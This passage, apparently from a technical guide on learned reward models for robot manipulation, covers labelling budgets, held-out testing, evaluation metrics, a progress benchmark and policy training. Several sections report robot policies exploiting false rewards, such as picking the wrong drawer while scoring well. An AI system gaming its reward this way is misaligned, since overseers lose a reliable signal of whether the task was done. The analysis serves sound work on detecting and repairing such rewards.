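Each labelled scene contains about 18 episodes, one per grasp attempt, so 16 scenes contain roughly 280 labels. Hong and colleagues also reported results by number of labelled attempts, on a separate set of 128 test scenes. With 1,071 unlabelled recordings, the network reached 61.5% from 32 labels, 65.5% from 63 and 70.6% from 122. Without the unlabelled recordings, it needed 2,797 labels to reach 70.3%. The simulator supplied all the labels, but if a person spent ten seconds on each, 122 would take about 20 minutes and 2,797 would take nearly eight hours.

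The part of the recording shown to the model affected how well it separated successes from failures more than the number of labels did. This was measured as the chance that the model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.50. With 16 labelled scenes, the model reached 0.66 on a clip that ended before the gripper closed, 0.85 on one around the closing and 0.95 on one 0.6 seconds later. A model that saw only the scene and the plan, with no recording of the attempt, reached only 0.70 with all 158 labelled scenes. Before collecting more labels, a team should check that its clips include the moment that decides the outcome.

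### Why no single number carries over

Longer tasks take more hours to label, but they don't necessarily need more episodes. After training on 15 episodes per task, Grana's error was 0.156 on a circuit task with up to 3 subtasks, 0.226 on a toy firetruck with up to 9, and 0.256 on a second toy car with up to 18. Its error was 0.308 on the airplane, which has as many subtasks as the firetruck. An episode usually shows each subtask once, so 15 episodes give about 15 examples of each, whether the task has 3 subtasks or 18.

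The variety of those examples is probably more important. Chen and colleagues also trained SARM to judge robots taking dishes out of a rack, which is shorter than folding a shirt and involves no cloth. But the number and position of the dishes vary, and the robot sometimes has to pass a dish from one hand to the other. SARM correctly sorted 30 of 36 dish attempts into successes, partial successes and failures, compared with 35 of 36 for shirts. The two training sets may have differed in size, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

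Hong and colleagues give a cleaner comparison from four other simulated tasks with 150 labelled training scenes each. The table shows how often a network trained only on verdicts chose a successful action, and how many percentage points it gained from using all 150 scenes.

| Task | Success with 16 labelled scenes | Gain from using all 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over a block | 96.4% | 0.6 |
| Stamping a seal | 64.3% | 1.3 |
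| Putting a can in a basket | 69.8% | 4.7 |
| Adjusting a bottle | 58.1% | 6.6 |

A task can have a low success rate because none of the available actions work reliably, in which case more labels may help very little. On the stamping task, the network failed in about a third of trials even with every scene labelled. Picking the best available action with hindsight succeeded only 67.5% of the time, so a better selector could have improved the success rate by almost nothing.

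### Ten hours of annotation

Suppose a team has ten hours to label four-minute assembly episodes. Marking boundaries and bad stretches takes six minutes per episode, so the team can label 100 episodes for training and testing combined. At this rate, labelling Cao and colleagues' test sets of 24 to 30 episodes would take 2.4 to 3 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for their 15 training episodes.

To compare ways of dividing the time, we assume that each doubling of the training set lowers the error by a fixed percentage. Based on the airplane results, that percentage is 6% for Grana and 15% for SARM. Two measurements aren't enough to confirm the assumption, so the errors below for 75 and 41 episodes are rough estimates.

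| Use of ten hours | Training episodes | Test episodes | Error, Grana | Error, SARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 100 | 0 | 0.262 | 0.485 |
| Test set without review | 75 | 25 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Test set with two reviewers | 41 | 25 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

The last row assumes that each reviewer watches every test episode once at normal speed, which adds eight minutes per episode. With a pretrained model like Grana, this review is the best use of the time. It makes the model about 0.02 of a subtask less accurate but gives the team a reliable way to tell whether the model works. Review matters more for the test set because a mistake there distorts every later comparison, while scattered mistakes in the training set partly average out.

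A much smaller test set would save little labelling and make the results less precise. If the standard deviation of errors across episodes is 0.15, an average over ten episodes has a standard error of about 0.05, as large as Grana's entire gain on the airplane from 85 more training episodes. With 25 test episodes, the standard error is 0.03. Testing both models on the same episodes further reduces the uncertainty in comparing them.

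SARM's shirt-folding results suggest that splitting the task into finer stages is a weaker choice. Marks for bad stretches are worth keeping, except in clean, successful demonstrations. Leaving them out everywhere would raise the number of labelled episodes from 100 to 136, but by the same estimate the extra episodes would lower Grana's error by less than 0.01, even if the missing marks did no harm.

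The team doesn't have to commit all ten hours at once. It takes about 7.3 hours to label and review the 25 test episodes and label 15 training episodes. Fitting the model to 5, 10 and then all 15 training episodes shows how fast the test error falls as episodes are added, without more labelling. If the error is still falling quickly, the remaining time can go to 26 more episodes of the same mix. If it has levelled off, those 26 should be episodes in which the robot struggles with the subtask that has the largest test error.

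## Testing the reward model before a policy is trained on it

Relabelling spreads the reward model's mistakes across all the stored episodes, so a team should look for them first. This requires labelled episodes held out from training, and labelling them takes hours that could otherwise go to labelling training episodes. The result also depends heavily on which episodes the team picks and how it computes the score.

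### Setting episodes aside

Careful teams hold back two sets of episodes. They use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, such as versions with different learning rates or success thresholds, and the test set to measure the chosen version once. If a team tries 50 versions and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score is probably too high, because the version was chosen partly for getting lucky on the validation episodes.

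Konyushkova and colleagues used 325 labeled episodes for validation across their four simulated tasks, compared with 110 training episodes with timestep labels. At the sketching speeds Rahtz and colleagues recorded, a person would need 3.3 to 5.2 hours to label the validation episodes and 1.1 to 1.8 hours to label the 110 training episodes.

Smaller test sets leave a lot of uncertainty about a classifier's accuracy. *GroundedDream* (2026), which trains policies on imagined robot video, recorded 80 episodes of each real-robot task. It used 50 to train a success classifier, 15 to set the threshold for declaring success, and 15 to test the classifier. If a classifier judges 14 of 15 episodes correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 99%.

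A reward model meant for new tasks should be tested on task descriptions that it didn't see in training. Lee and colleagues kept every task description in only one of the training, validation and test sets. A person also checked each test label and discarded the ones that didn't match the video. However, GPT-5 mini had already filtered the automatically generated examples, and the annotators could read its explanations while checking the labels. GPT-5 mini came second of 22 models on the benchmark, ahead of the larger GPT-5. It also beat GPT-5 on episodes with human scores from RoboArena, so the filter can't explain its whole lead, but a benchmark still shouldn't rank a model that helped select its test labels.

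### Why the mix of episodes matters

Wang and colleagues compared their rule of picking the peak nearest the previous estimate with taking the median of the predicted bins. On parcel handling, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.0110 for the nearest peak and 0.0109 for the median. On bottle scanning, the average error was 0.033 for the nearest peak and 0.060 for the median.

Only one of the 196 parcel test episodes contained a mistake, compared with 25 of the 120 bottle episodes. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a team with only the parcel results would have had no reason to prefer the nearest peak.

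A model can fail to recognise mistakes and still have a low average error, even on a test set with many mistakes, because mistakes are brief. In the bottle data, marked mistakes take up about 3% of the frames between the start and end of the task. A model that was wrong by 0.30 on all the marked frames and perfect everywhere else would have an average error of about 0.01, less than a third of the error of Wang and colleagues' model.

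### Measuring success predictions

If only 10 of an episode's 200 frames show success, a model that never predicts success is 95% accurate. Three other measures deal with this problem:

- **Precision** is the share of predicted success frames that really show success.
- **Recall** is the share of real success frames that the model finds.
- The **F-score** combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

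The useful model in this table predicts success on 12 frames and is right on 8 of them.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts success | 95% | Undefined | 0% | 0 |
| Always predicts success | 5% | 5% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Useful model | 97% | 67% | 80% | 0.73 |

A model that never predicts success can score almost as high on accuracy as a useful one, and recall alone favours a model that always predicts success. Konyushkova and colleagues tried both measures first and abandoned them because success frames were so rare. They also rejected the loss on held-out episodes, because it treated unlabelled frames as zeros and would have penalised a model for recognising a success in one of them.

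All the figures in the table depend on a threshold, such as counting any probability above 0.5 as a success. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. The *area under the precision-recall curve* summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds. It is 1 if every success frame scores higher than every other frame, and about 0.05 if the scores are random, because 5% of the frames in this example show success.

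Precision and recall also show which kind of error a model makes. The classifier for *GroundedDream* judged 468 of 500 simulated episodes correctly, an accuracy of 93.6%. It predicted 292 successes (58.4%) when there were 276 (55.2%). These figures imply that it classified 24 failures as successes and 8 successes as failures, which gives a precision of 92% and a recall of 97%. Accuracy alone doesn't show that false successes were three times as common as missed ones, or that about one failure in nine would have earned a reward.

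### Measuring progress predictions

For numerical labels, the simplest measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and label:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

Here r̂ᵢ is the prediction for episode or timestep i, rᵢ is its label, and N is the number of episodes or timesteps. On Lee and colleagues' scale from 1 to 5, an error of 0.665 means predictions are off by about two thirds of a level on average.

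The measure ignores the direction of an error. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed, which was four levels too high, and 2 to an attempt that opened it, which was three levels too low. These errors count almost equally, but only the first rewards a failure. A team should therefore also report the average signed error, separately for successes and failures.

*Rank correlation* measures whether two lists of values put the same items in the same order. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items, then without ties

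ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when they are opposite and near 0 when they are unrelated. Many projects compute it between predicted progress and time on successful episodes, because later frames in those episodes should usually score higher.

### Why a clock would pass

Annotator A's invented sketch of the stacking episode had the values 0.05, 0.30, 0.60, 0.15, 0.65 and 0.95 at six successive timesteps. The fourth is low because the green block has just slipped. The values rank 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 and 6. The squared differences between these ranks and the timestep numbers sum to 6, which gives a Spearman correlation with time of 0.83. A reward model that reproduced the sketch perfectly would therefore score lower than one that ignored the video and output only the elapsed time, which would score 1.

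Wang and colleagues avoid this by computing the correlation with their progress labels, which fall during mistakes. A perfect model then scores 1 even if the robot drops something. But rank correlation ignores the size of errors, so it can disagree with the mean absolute error. On bottle scanning, SARM had the better rank correlation (0.978 against 0.959) but a slightly worse mean absolute error (0.035 against 0.033).

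The fall-and-recovery test by Cao and colleagues also exposes a clock, because any score that never falls gets 0.

### Does a better score lead to a better policy?

These measures are useful only if they predict how well a policy will do. Konyushkova and colleagues compared precision, F-score and area under the curve with the final return of policies on the box and insertion tasks. All three correlated with return, but not strongly. The sup-and-flat models had the highest scores and reliably led to good policies. It was hard to tell in advance which of the other models would work best.

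Some ORIL models for insertion scored low on all three measures but still produced useful policies. One possible reason is that a success frame with a predicted reward of 0.45 counts as a miss at a threshold of 0.5, even if every failure scores lower. The area under the curve doesn't depend on the threshold, and it was low too, so the policy algorithm must also have tolerated real errors. Another algorithm might not tolerate them. When the team gave the same learned rewards to two algorithms, CRR did reasonably well on all four tasks, while D4PG hardly learned anything, even though it had scored reasonably well on two of them with true rewards.

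Lee and colleagues report a stronger relationship, with a correlation of 0.83 between lower reward-model error and higher policy success. They compared the original model, before any training, with versions saved at several stages of training. They measured each version's error on held-out episodes from three simulated tasks in Robomimic, a robot-manipulation benchmark, and then trained policies with each version.

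Versions of one model tend to improve in every respect as training goes on, so this experiment can't show which improvement helped the policies. It also doesn't show that the measure can be used to choose between different kinds of model. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It compares five types of robot policy that copy demonstrations by their error in predicting the recorded actions of unseen episodes. Among policies trained on 200 episodes, the types with lower error tended to do worse on the robot, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between error and success. The type with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials.

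Within one type, success rose as error fell, with a correlation of −0.48. But training on more episodes raises success and lowers error, and the number of episodes alone would have produced the same correlation. Among policies trained on equal numbers of episodes, the correlation was 0.11, which could easily be chance. The study didn't test reward models, but the same problem could affect any comparison between stages of training.

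In Lee and colleagues' real-robot trials, RoboReward 8B produced better policies than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on both tasks, and it also had a lower benchmark error (0.665 against 0.906). With only two models, the benchmark order would match the policy order by chance half the time on each task. The overall benchmark figures also average over large differences between robots. RoboReward had a lower error on the Bridge recordings, the benchmark source most closely related to the robot in these trials (0.770 against 1.000), but Gemini had a lower error on the Berkeley RPT recordings (0.442 against 0.674). A team should therefore test reward models on its own robot and task, whatever their public ranking.

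Cao and colleagues studied the case closest to that of a team with a stored dataset. They measured the error of four reward sources on 50 unseen tasks, then used each source to score the same recordings of two tasks and trained policies by offline reinforcement learning. On both tasks, policies trained with lower-error sources succeeded at least as often as those trained with higher-error ones. The study compared different models rather than stages of one model, and it kept the recordings and policy training fixed.

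The numbers are small, though, and the best policy beat the next by only three successes on each task. Even if error were unrelated to success, ranking the four sources by error would match their ranking by success on one task about 1 time in 24, and more often if ties count as agreement. The second task adds less evidence than it seems to, because it involves the same four sources.

Liang and colleagues also found in *ROBOMETER* that improvements in reward scores carried over to policies. On two tasks, the full reward model trained policies faster than versions without failure data or without comparisons between episodes. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues, by contrast, found only a weak relationship between ranking accuracy and policy success. The evidence supports using a held-out test to discard clearly bad reward models, but it gives little basis for choosing between two models with similar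 scores.

### RRM-Bench-1K

The survey of reward models by Liang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *ROBOMETER*, includes a benchmark built around cases that a model tracking only elapsed time would get wrong. RRM-Bench-1K, from November 2026, has 1,117 videos of policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of real robot. Annotators marked completions, failed attempts and losses of earlier progress, and a rule turned these marks into a progress curve that falls when the robot loses progress.

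The team tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general vision-language models and one model that chooses between fixed answers. In the main test, an evaluator's score had to move in the right direction from one second to the next. Progress changed at 17,381 of these steps, and about one in ten of those changes (1,702) was a fall. The table shows four of the evaluators and the control that reads only elapsed time. Flora-Rewarder and VLAC-Cut are specialised reward models, and GPT-6.1 Sol is a general model that scored all the images of a video in order.

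| Evaluator | Correlation with time | Ranking of final results | F-score on falls | False credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 6% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 3% |
| ROBOMETER | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 9% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 50% |

The ranking column shows Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of attempts ranked in the right order minus the number ranked in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. False credit is the share of 34 failed attempts whose final score was at least the median final score of complete successes at the same task. The clock's false credit is 100% because it gives every attempt the same final score.

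No evaluator scored higher than the clock on correlation with time, and none was good at recognising falls in progress. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F-score on falls, with a precision of 74% and a recall of 24%, so it missed about three quarters of them. Most specialised models predicted too many falls. For 17 of the 18 that scored single-camera video, only 11% to 21% of predicted falls were real, compared with 10% for random guesses. If the reward is the change in progress, each false fall penalises a useful movement.

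Some videos show a robot moving without the intended effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. In one, the robot makes the motion of watering a plant without watering it, and six of nine evaluators kept or raised their scores afterwards.

**Broken constraints** include wrong objects and wrong destinations. Progress fell at 54 steps because the robot had put something in the wrong place. The general models detected between 4% and 35% of these falls when they compared two images at a time, and at most 6% when they scored a whole video. No specialised model detected more than half. The general models responded much more often to dropped objects, probably because a drop looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like success unless it is checked against the instruction.

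**Lost achievements.** In one video, a robot putting books away knocks over the shelf. Scores from five of nine evaluators then dropped to 0.05 or below, but scores from two ended higher than before. Across all such losses, ROBOMETER detected 55%, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none. These percentages are rough because they come from only 66 losses in seven attempts.

The team scored the same attempts from cameras that showed the decisive moment and cameras that didn't. The poorer view lowered direction scores for 24 of 26 evaluators. When a robot successfully put a bottle opener in a drawer, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which didn't show the opener going in.

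None of the evaluators could indicate that a view was insufficient. When comparing two images from videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general models still predicted progress at 55% to 99% of steps, partly because the prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" as answers. Extra cameras helped models with a separate input for each camera. Using videos from three cameras improved the direction scores of four versions of Robo-Dopamine by 0.07 to 0.10. The direction score is the average of the F-scores for rises and falls.

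A model that fails these tests may still be good enough for a simpler job. Of the specialised models, RoboReward had the lowest F-score on falls, at 0.07. But 93% of the attempts in its top tenth by final score were complete successes, compared with 47% of attempts chosen at random. It could help a team pick good episodes to copy, but changes in its score would be a poor reward for individual movements.

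Liang and colleagues ran the models without adapting them to the 52 tasks, so a model fitted to a team's own labelled episodes may do much better. They also didn't train any policies, so the benchmark doesn't show how many missed falls a policy can tolerate.

### A test set in five parts

A project can apply the same approach to its own task. For stacking, the test set could have these five groups.

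| Group | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | The green block settles on the red one, early in some episodes and late in others | Precision and recall on success frames |
| Near misses | The gripper holds the green block just above the red one until the recording stops | Share of episodes that wrongly reach the success threshold |
| Drops and recoveries | The green block slips and the gripper picks it up again | Share of drops where the score falls and later recovers |
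| Wrong objects | The blue block ends up on the red one | Share of episodes whose final score reaches the median for real successes |
| Blocked views | The arm hides both blocks from one camera | Change in score compared with a clear view of the same episode |

If two cameras recorded an episode and one camera's view was blocked, annotators can label the episode from the clear view, and the team can run the reward model on both views without labeling the blocked one separately.

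Random sampling would find too few examples for some groups. In RRM-Bench-1K, wrong placements caused 3% of the falls and lost achievements caused 4%. An operator may have to stage such cases, and the recordings that Tian and colleagues want for training would also work for testing. Staged failures can look different from the robot's own, so real ones should replace them as they occur.

Twenty episodes in each of the first four groups make 80 to label. At 36 to 58 seconds per sketch, that takes 48 to 77 minutes, or about twice as long with a second annotator. If a model makes no mistakes on 20 wrong-object episodes, its true failure rate on them is probably below 14%. With no mistakes on only six episodes, the rate is probably below 39%.

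Fully labeling 80 four-minute assembly episodes would take 8 hours, and almost 11 more for two reviewers. A team could instead label a 30-second clip around each important event, which would take about an hour for 80 clips at Grana's annotation speed. A model with a long memory would still need the earlier video as input, but that video wouldn't need labels.

The team should keep the five results separate because an average can hide failure in one group. If the groups are equal in size, a model that fails on every wrong object and passes everything else still averages 80%. The team can set a minimum for each group before it sees any results, with the strictest limits on near misses and wrong objects, because a policy will learn to produce whatever behavior the model overrates. It should also use the same episodes to test a model that bases reward only on elapsed time and one that always predicts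 success. If either does well on a measure, a good result on that measure is weak evidence that the reward model works.

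## Training the policy and repairing wrong rewards

After testing the reward model, a team runs it over every stored episode and trains a policy on the predicted rewards. The policy tends to expose errors that the tests missed, because training pushes it towards behaviour that the model scores too highly.

Relabelling takes no human time, but with a large model it can take a lot of computing time. Cao and colleagues report that Grana takes 0.156 seconds to score one moment on an H100 graphics processor. At one score per second of video, DeepMind's 193 hours of rigid-object recordings would take about 30 hours. GPT-6, selecting subtasks and estimating progress in the same way, takes 41.55 seconds per score, so the same recordings would take about 11 months unless many queries ran at once. The team has to relabel after every repair, because the old rewards still contain the mistakes.

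### Progress as a level, a change or a weight

The simplest reward is the predicted level at each timestep, which Cabi and colleagues use. This can go wrong when an episode ends as soon as the robot finishes. In the invented example below, one robot sets the green block down at the fourth timestep, while the other keeps holding it above the red block. Progress starts at 0 in both episodes.

| Robot | Progress at successive timesteps | Sum of levels | Sum of changes |
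|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 (episode ends) | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Lingers | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 3.9 | 0.8 |

Summing levels gives the robot that never lets go a higher total than the one that finishes, while summing changes reverses that order. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of the same problem with any bonus that repeats at every step. The problem disappears if the episode always runs for six timesteps, even when the robot finishes early, because the finished stack then earns 4.5. DeepMind's stacking episodes normally ran for all 200 timesteps, so levels were a reasonable choice.

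Discounting complicates the sum of changes. If Φ is the predicted progress, the discounted sum over T timesteps is

Σ γᵗ [Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀ⁻¹ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹ Φ(sₜ)

where the last sum runs from timestep 1 to T − 1. That sum is a small reward for the level of progress. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) calls this a "semantic trap" and concludes that a policy will rush to a high-progress state and stay there. The conclusion is too strong, because waiting still earns nothing and finishing still earns something. With γ = 0.9, the robot that finishes gets 0.86 and the one that lingers gets 0.71. The real danger is a fast route to a dead end. At Grana's discount of 0.997 per timestep, an immediate rise to 0.8 that leads nowhere is worth more than a full completion whose progress all arrives 75 timesteps later.

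Potential-based shaping removes this distortion by adding γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) to a separate reward for completing the task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that this preserves the ranking of policies however wrong Φ is, provided that Φ is treated as zero once an episode has ended. *Event2Reward* follows this rule. In the table, with γ = 1, resetting Φ to zero at the end cancels all the progress reward in both rows, so they differ only in the completion reward.

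Shaping's guarantee depends entirely on the completion reward, which a stored dataset doesn't have. A person has to judge whether each episode succeeded, or a model has to predict it, and shaping doesn't correct a failed episode marked as a success. The guarantee also covers only the ranking of policies, not whether training finds a good one, so wrong progress predictions can still lead to a bad policy when data is limited.

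Researchers can also use predicted progress to choose which recorded actions a policy copies. Chen and colleagues measure the change in SARM's prediction over 25 actions, or about 0.8 seconds, and turn it into a weight for imitation. A fall gets a weight of 0, and a rise of more than 0.01 gets a weight of 1. That threshold corresponds to folding a shirt in roughly 90 seconds, a pace that only the fastest 5% of demonstrations reach. Smaller rises get a weight that depends on how they compare with the average change.

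Cao and colleagues use three weights: 1, 0.5 and 0. A human operator's action gets a weight of 1 if its pace would complete a subtask in less than about 9.5 seconds, and a pause gets 0.5.

When training weights the recorded actions, a false reward can only make the policy copy one of them too strongly. But each weight reflects predicted progress over less than a second. If the gripper releases a bad grasp to take a better one, predicted progress falls and the release gets a weight of 0, even if the episode succeeded because of it. Reinforcement learning can credit the release with the progress that follows.

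### The early robot results

Cabi and colleagues trained each policy for 400,000 updates. A quarter of every training batch came from the target task and the rest from the whole store. They tested the policies from ten starting positions in each of three conditions: familiar objects, harder objects and layouts, and green objects that were not in the training data. They also retrained the policies without parts of the method, keeping the reward model fixed. The last column gives the total number of trials, assuming one per starting position.

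| Policy training | Lifting: normal, hard, unseen | Stacking: normal, hard, unseen | Successes in 60 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80%, 80%, 50% | 60%, 40%, 40% | 35 |
| Without random movement | 80%, 70%, 20% | 50%, 30%, 30% | 28 |
| Only the task's own episodes | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 10%, 0% | 1 |
| Predicting only the average return | 30%, 20%, 10% | 20%, 0%, 0% | 8 |

On a third task, lifting a cloth, the full method succeeded in 74% of 50 trials.

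Training only on the task's own episodes failed almost completely, even though the store held plenty of data for each task (41 hours of lifting and 56 hours of stacking). Cabi and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than quantity, because a policy trained on few bad actions for its task has little basis for identifying them.

The benefit of the random-movement recordings is less certain. Removing them led to seven fewer successes in 60 trials, which could be chance, and three of those seven were in lifting unseen objects. The recordings take almost no effort to collect and need no labels, so even a small benefit would make them worth keeping.

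### Why the policy algorithm matters

Cabi and colleagues used an algorithm similar to D4PG. Konyushkova and colleagues found D4PG almost useless with a learned reward, but CRR, the other algorithm they tested, did well with the same reward.

D4PG and CRR both train a critic, a network that estimates the future reward of an action. Suppose the recordings contain a steady carry, which the critic scores at 0.6, and a clumsy one, which it scores at 0.4. The critic also mistakenly gives 0.9 to a sudden jerk that appears in no recording. D4PG adjusts the policy towards whatever the critic scores highest, so it moves towards the jerk. CRR imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that the critic scores higher, so it copies the steady carry. Konyushkova and colleagues offer this difference as an intuitive explanation and say that it needs further study.

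It doesn't explain how Cabi and colleagues succeeded, because their algorithm had no correction to keep the policy near the recorded actions. The two projects also differed in many other ways.

| | Cabi and colleagues | Konyushkova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Real robot | Simulated arm |
| Reward labels | Graded curves | Success or failure |
| Labelled training episodes per task | About 530 to 1,080, including many robot attempts | 16 to 371, all successful |
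| Repair rounds | Two or three | None |
| Stored episodes | About 37,000, from many tasks | About 8,000 per task |
| Selection of policies | Several trained, the most promising tried on the robot | Three random seeds per setting |

Nobody has varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed. The repair rounds are a likely reason, since D4PG pushes the policy toward actions the critic overrates, and each round corrects some of those errors. Graded rewards could also have helped, because they distinguish better unfinished moments from worse ones. A project with few labels and no plan to repair its rewards has good reason to choose an algorithm that stays close to recorded actions.

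That choice makes a good policy weaker evidence of a good reward model. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports that on many benchmark datasets, offline reinforcement learning produced good policies even when every reward was zero or had the wrong sign. Cautious algorithms learn to stay within the recorded behaviour, and if most of that behaviour is good, the policy will be too. To find out what the labels contributed, a team needs a control policy trained on the same episodes with zero rewards or equal weights.

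### Shirts, airplanes and toy cars

Chen and colleagues included such controls. They had 200 hours of shirt-folding demonstrations and a reward model trained on about 700 labelled episodes. All policies started from π0. The table shows results after 40,000 training steps, with 12 trials per cell.

| Training data and weights | Starting from a flat shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
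| All 200 hours, equal weights | 1 (8%) | 0 |
| 20 hours of episodes under two minutes, equal weights | 7 (58%) | 0 |
| All 200 hours, weights from ReWiND | 6 (50%) | 3 (25%) |
| All 200 hours, weights from SARM | 10 (83%) | 8 (67%) |

Keeping only the short episodes took no annotation and achieved most of the improvement on flat shirts. It achieved nothing on crumpled shirts, where SARM's weights led to eight successes. But those weights depended on stage annotations. If the 700 episodes lasted two minutes each, marking their stages would have taken about 26 hours at the speed Cao and colleagues measured for marking boundaries.

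The comparison with ReWiND suggests that a better reward model produces a better policy, but the difference between eight successes and three could be due to chance (p is about 0.10). The whole experiment also uses weighted imitation, not reinforcement learning.

Cao and colleagues used Grana's rewards for offline reinforcement learning on the two short tasks already described. They trained the policies on only 50 and 45 recordings of a policy that had learned by imitation, and the new policies succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and 8 of 12.

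On the long airplane and car tasks, the team used Grana for weighted imitation instead. A policy trained on 20 demonstrations succeeded in 25% of trials. In the first round, they added 12 episodes in which a person corrected the robot. In the second, they started from the best first-round policy and replaced those 12 episodes with 12 new successful episodes from that policy. Each cell again has 12 trials.

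| Round and task | Equal weights | SARM2's weights | Grana's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, airplane | 5 (42%) | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| First, car | 5 (42%) | 5 (42%) | 7 (58%) |
| Second, airplane | 6 (50%) | Not tested | 9 (75%) |
| Second, car | 5 (42%) | Not tested | 8 (67%) |

Grana's weights added only two or three successes in each of the four comparisons, but together they gave 31 successes in 48 trials, against 21 without them. The second round is more informative for labelling because all 12 new episodes had succeeded, so success verdicts would not have been enough to separate the useful actions from the useless ones.

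Each reward model for these tasks required about ten hours of annotation, while the policies copied only 32 episodes. Cao and colleagues did not test whether spending those ten hours recording additional demonstrations would have helped more.

Predicted progress can also improve a policy's performance without retraining. On a tractor-assembly task, the policy proposed four movements, with a predicted video of each, whenever it got stuck. Grana scored the last frame of each video, and the robot carried out the movement with the highest score. It completed 9 of 10 assemblies this way, compared with 2 of 10 when the policy acted alone.

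### Finding a false reward and removing it

In early rounds, the policies that Cabi and colleagues trained often exploited "delusions", the team's term for high rewards given to undesired behaviour. To correct these rewards, annotators sketched rewards for some of the episodes that scored well but achieved nothing, and the team repeated the training cycle. Two or three rounds were usually enough.

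In the stacking task, the first policy picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to place it, and the third succeeded. The improvement can't be credited to the new labels alone, because the store of episodes also grew between rounds. The first policy had about 82% of the final data and the second about 94%.

Adding labels to correct a false reward may not remove it. Cabi and colleagues' losses may lower the predictions for a useless episode only to 0.7, which could still give it a total reward of 140 over 200 timesteps. That is more than the 120 for a good stacking episode that averages 0.4 for 120 timesteps and 0.9 for the remaining 80. A team should therefore check the refitted model's total reward for the mislabelled-as-good episodes before training again. Rewards based on changes in the prediction are safer in this case, because a prediction that stays at the same wrong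 level adds nothing after the first jump.

Repair is faster when the robot learns online. In the USB insertion experiment, the annotator could respond to a false reward while the policy was still learning to exploit it. With a stored dataset, the same correction requires another full round of policy training. The USB insertion policy learned from scratch, without stored data, and its average success passed 80% within eight hours. Sketching the 100 demonstrations and about 65 practice attempts would take 1.7 to 2.7 hours at the 36 to 58 seconds per sketch that Rahtz and colleagues recorded.

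A repaired reward may also stop working if a later policy trains for longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this outside robotics by training new policies from scratch on rewards that human feedback had corrected. The new policies were nearly optimal at traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic management. But the glucose policy got worse when it trained for many more steps than the repair process had used. The paper recommends keeping the amount of training the same as in the repair process.

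### When success and failure rise together

Cabi and colleagues could see their policies' mistakes. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a false reward that is easier to miss because the policy also improves at its task.

The simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The policy first learned from demonstrations, then practised for 5,040 episodes per run, with ROBOMETER's predicted probability of success as its reward and no further labels. Separate runs used the simulator's true measure of completion as the reward. The team tested every policy on 512 simulated episodes, then ran three policies per reward on a real arm, with 120 trials per table row. In a wrong-drawer failure, the robot pulled the upper drawer further open and did not complete the task.

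| Reward during practice | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| ROBOMETER | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With ROBOMETER's reward, wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled on the real robot, even though the reward appeared to work when judged by success alone. RoboReward produced the same pattern in simulation.

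The usual accuracy test would not have revealed the problem either. In the starting policy's episodes, ROBOMETER scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer, barely better than guessing. The overall figure was high because most failures were attempts that achieved very little, and ROBOMETER easily distinguished those from successes.

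Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that rewards a policy but penalises it for moving far from its starting behaviour. The best policy under that penalty produces each episode with probability

π(episode) ∝ π₀(episode) · e^(r/β)

where π₀ is the starting policy, r is the episode's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all episodes. It doesn't need to score higher than success.

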